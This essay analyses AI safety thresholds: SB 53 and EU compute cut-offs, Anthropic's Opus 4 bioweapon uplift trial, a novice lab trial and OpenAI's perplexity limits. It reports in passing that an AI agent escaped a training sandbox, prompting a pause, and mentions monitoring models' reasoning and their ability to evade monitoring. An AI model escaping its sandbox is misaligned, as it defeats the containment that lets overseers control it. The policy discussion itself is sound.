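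A company can use a very large model to write training material, known as synthetic data, for a smaller one. The EU counts the computation used to generate that data towards the smaller model's total, but SB 53's definition doesn't mention it. A small model could therefore gain some of a large model's abilities without reaching SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### Which models the threshold misses

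Anthropic may still be subject to SB 53. The law's definition of a frontier developer, as quoted by the California Department of Technology, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. The word "most" does not rule out larger models, and a commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most capable released models, used more than 10²⁶ operations.

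According to the National Law Review, SB 53 requires a report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. A frontier developer's other models don't need one. Suppose a company trains one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and never releases it, then releases a more capable model trained with 9 × 10²⁵. The company is a frontier developer because of the first model, but it doesn't have to report on the model it released.

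Better training methods will make this problem worse. The same commenter guesses that methods introduced in 2026 made each operation about three times as effective at building capabilities. If that happened every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two. A fixed compute threshold would then miss models as capable as those it once caught.

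Anthropic seems to have expected its models to exceed the threshold eventually. In March 2025 it told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note posted by Willison (2025).

Legislators could lower the threshold, but former White House adviser David Sacks objects that a federal cutoff of 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller developers and favour rich ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He put leading models at around 10²⁷ operations, which fits poorly with what Kaplan wrote a few days later. His worry about small developers is still reasonable, but legislators could address much of it by lowering the compute threshold while keeping a revenue threshold for the more expensive duties.

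Kaplan's disclosure was voluntary. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish how much compute they used to train a model, so the state's transparency reports wouldn't have revealed that the threshold was missing important models. The EU, by contrast, requires providers to tell the Commission when a model reaches the EU threshold and to record training compute in documentation that the AI Office can request. Regulators could use these records to see how many models a new compute threshold would cover, but not how dangerous those models are.

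### The Claude Opus 4 decision

Companies have had to rely on tests to judge whether their models have crossed capability thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards to keep it from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and with tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic called the step precautionary because it had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

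Part of the evidence was an uplift trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the general method as having novices attempt a simulated task with or without a model and measuring how much the model raises their success rate. In Anthropic's written version, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders scored the plans against a rubric. The trial was small, with around ten people in each group.

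| Group | Average score | Relative to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 points | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 points | 1.7 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 points | 2.5 |

Anthropic had earlier estimated from threat modelling that a ratio of 2.8 or less would mean minimal added risk and that 5 or more would mean significant added risk. Opus 4's result was below both figures, so a company that treated them as firm cut-offs could have released the model under its old safeguards. Anthropic instead considered the result too close, given its other tests and the uncertainty.

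The uncertainty was large. The ratio could be as low as 50/38, or 1.3, using the least favourable ends of the two ranges, and as high as 76/12, or 6.3, using the most favourable. These are rough extremes, not a confidence interval, but both cut-offs fall between them.

A ratio of scores also doesn't measure uplift in the sense used in a risk model, because someone whose plan scores 63% isn't necessarily 2.5 times as likely to succeed as someone whose plan scores 25%. Both plans might fail in the laboratory, or the better plan might fix the one mistake that made success impossible with the other. Turning the trial result into a change in risk required a judgement about how plans relate to outcomes, which no written test can check.

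Anthropic ran these tests because its own policy required them, not because an AI safety law did. It released Opus 4 before SB 53 passed and before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. It also chose the trial and the cut-offs itself. The case shows that a company can act on a capability threshold under considerable uncertainty if its rule is to add safeguards when it can't rule out a danger. Under a rule that required proof of danger, the same trial would probably have led to no change.

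### A trial with novices in a laboratory

In a later trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt physical laboratory tasks using either the internet alone or the internet with AI models. Together, the tasks stood in for a sensitive biological workflow. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators didn't know which group each participant was in.

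| Outcome | Internet only (76 people) | With AI models (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core workflow | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) |

The AI group did slightly worse at completing the workflow, which was the main outcome, but the difference was well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. In a later analysis, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

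So few people finished the workflow that the trial can't rule out a large effect, so it doesn't prove that the models of mid-2025 were safe. A standard 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. This interval includes values well above and well below 2, the most uplift a regulator could permit in the earlier worked example.

A larger trial would help. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. This would be expensive, but governments or the largest AI companies could afford it. However, developers would probably have released several newer models by the time the results came out.

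The trial is still better evidence than written tests in one important respect, because it measured what people did. It suggests that high scores on biology benchmarks can overstate how much a model helps a novice in the lab. A developer could reasonably use that result to question a threshold based on written plans, but would find it harder to justify removing safeguards. The trial tested older models and one group of novices, and the pooled estimate still suggests that the models helped somewhat.

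A mandated audit could include a trial like this, but none of the laws so far requires one.

### A threshold met on expected progress

In November 2026, Anthropic reported meeting a different threshold, for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, without pointing to any single model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing for its planned share sale, which says that Anthropic based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

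The safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says Anthropic doesn't think the model has met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other about the company's direction.

Securities law therefore produced a mandated record about a safety threshold. A company that sells shares has to disclose important risks, and false statements can be costly. But the filing reports a decision Anthropic had already made, without the measurements behind it. A regulator couldn't use it to work out whether doubling is the right threshold or whether another company has reached it.

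Even outside experts depend on private evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public material, including internal tests of AI research and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR received answers to more than two dozen questions.

If AI starts to speed up AI research sharply, a company that waits for proof from a finished model may have little time left to strengthen its safeguards. Acting on a forecast would give it more time, but forecasts are easy to adjust. A company under commercial pressure could forecast slower progress and postpone the decision, and outsiders would struggle to show that the forecast was wrong.

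### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a more measurable quantity, perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a test document, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next, then over n tokens

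log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

This is also called the loss, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Its perplexity would be e^0.69, or 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures. The last column assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula.

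| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability for each correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

The step from 0.76 to the next level is about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki doesn't claim to know which abilities will appear at that level and warns that developers may not be testing for them. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

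*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed such limits on 30 November and want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI also said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox. The incident led to that pause without any agreed perplexity limit.

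Perplexity's major advantage over compute is that it reflects gains in pretraining efficiency, which lower a model's perplexity without raising its operation count. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason. Kaplan's disclosure about models below 10²⁶ operations strengthens that argument.

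### Objections to a perplexity limit

The published numbers aren't comparable between companies. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its average loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. One company splits the document into 1,250 tokens and reports a loss of 0.80 per token. The other splits it into 1,600 tokens and reports 0.625. If companies had to stop when their reported loss fell below 0.68, the second would have to stop while the first could continue. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this.

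The companies would also need to test on the same text. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI measures its models on its own internal code. Anthropic uses its own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that readers can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the numbers. A regulator could keep a secret set of documents and test every model on it, though it would need access to models that companies haven't released.

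Kaplan's most important objection is that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning. oaoage lists some of the models that Kaplan compared, with their scores on a general capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores below o1 and o3. A rule that stopped models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

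Kaplan also objects that developers could change the measured loss by adjusting how they train the model or format the test. Another of Kaplan's objections is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be a more dangerous way to gain the same ability.

Pachocki's best reply is that the proposal already refers to "perplexity and other measurements". A developer could be required to stop at a certain loss or capability score, whichever its model reached first. That would catch o3 as well as GPT-4.5, but it would also bring back the problems with capability testing, such as weak elicitation, that made perplexity attractive.

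Kaplan prefers to combine measures of overall capability, of models' ability to evade monitoring and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes related measures of how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Some of these relate more directly to danger than perplexity does, because a model that predicts text well is less worrying if people can reliably monitor and stop it. But they are harder to define consistently across companies.

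Both companies published their curves voluntarily. A law could require such figures with fairly little extra work for developers, who already calculate them during training. If legislators specified the test text and the unit, they would have a comparable trend. They would still have to choose the first limit, because the proposal doesn't include one. Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of when new abilities will appear, not a suggested limit or an estimate of harm.

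### How officials can revise the legal thresholds

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't need a full new law. The Act requires the Commission to do so when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The European Parliament and the Council of member states then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three.

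The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, including after an alert from its scientific panel. This power would be useful if better methods took some models like the ones Kaplan describes below 10²⁵. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that its model should be exempt. The European threshold is therefore a presumption that officials can correct in both directions. The Commission doesn't appear to have changed the threshold so far.

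California's process is slower, because the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts on them. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* says the recommendations are meant to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards. Nobody has yet used this process to change a threshold. If the department recommended a new threshold in January and the legislature passed it in an ordinary bill in 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028.

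The department must take certain factors into account. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, these include input from academics, industry and others, and whether:

- developers can tell before training or release whether the law will apply to them
- the rule is simple to apply
- people outside the company can verify who is covered.

Compute does well on the first two but worse on the third than legislators may have assumed, since outsiders apparently overestimated the figures for Claude for some time. Perplexity would be no easier to verify from outside. Revenue is probably the easiest of these measures to check, at least for companies that publish accounts, but it does not indicate what a model can do.

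None of these factors requires the department to consider incident reports or developers' risk summaries when it reviews the threshold, which is the only one the state must review every year. The department may still consider them, and an incident involving a model below the threshold would be a strong reason to lower it. Legislators could make this mandatory by adding a sentence to the law.

Bommasani and colleagues recommended that governments be able to replace a metric as well as update its value. California's department can recommend either change. In November, the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), so the state may consider changing more than its definitions.

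### The dispute over waiting for evidence

People who want better AI rules disagree about how much evidence legislators need before they set a limit. Bommasani and colleagues favour disclosure that informs later rules, and don't think officials have to wait for disasters. They count modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence. Their own report supplied evidence to rule-makers. According to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the July 2025 amendments to SB 53 drew on the report's recommendations. Newsom had commissioned the report, so it didn't come from a mandated company record.

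The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi helped write similarly argues that companies hold much of the expertise, so the state should let them design their safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. It also says SB 53 shouldn't be treated as final. Some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports. They know the subject well, but readers should keep their employers' interests in mind.

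*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding too much evidence makes governments neglect some risks, because companies choose what to disclose and harms that have never happened leave no record. It also notes that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. The paper still values evidence. It argues that the first goal of regulation should be to produce it, and lists 15 ways to do so.

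Both sides want governments to make companies reveal more, and they differ mainly on what should happen in the meantime. Supporters of disclosure can reply that early limits often become outdated. For example, within three years the 10²⁶ threshold was missing models at the frontier. Casper and colleagues could answer that this is a reason to make limits easier to revise, and that those models would also have been missed if there had been no limit.

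Waiting may not settle the question either. In the earlier example, a tenfold uncertainty about the number of attackers left the permitted uplift anywhere from 1.1 to 11. If several years of better records cut that uncertainty to a factor of three, the permitted uplift would still range from about 1.3 to 4. The regulator would still have to choose whether to risk being too strict or too lenient, and developers would have released many models while it waited.

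Other critics think that SB 53 won't even produce trustworthy evidence. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, so the state has to rely heavily on what companies say about themselves.

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that the stronger SB 1047 was vetoed and so produced no records, while SB 53 passed and influenced laws in New York and Illinois. The Illinois law requires outside checking, so a modest first law can lead to a stricter one elsewhere. This is a good argument for having passed SB 53 in 2025, but a weaker one against adding audits now that the law is in force and its gaps are known.

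The Reason Foundation sees the California law's narrow scope as a strength, because it puts the heaviest duties on a few rich companies and leaves most developers alone, but only if the state keeps updating its definition of "frontier". Kaplan's figures suggest that an update is already due. If a narrow law misses some of the most capable models, it loses much of its benefit while the companies it covers still bear compliance costs.
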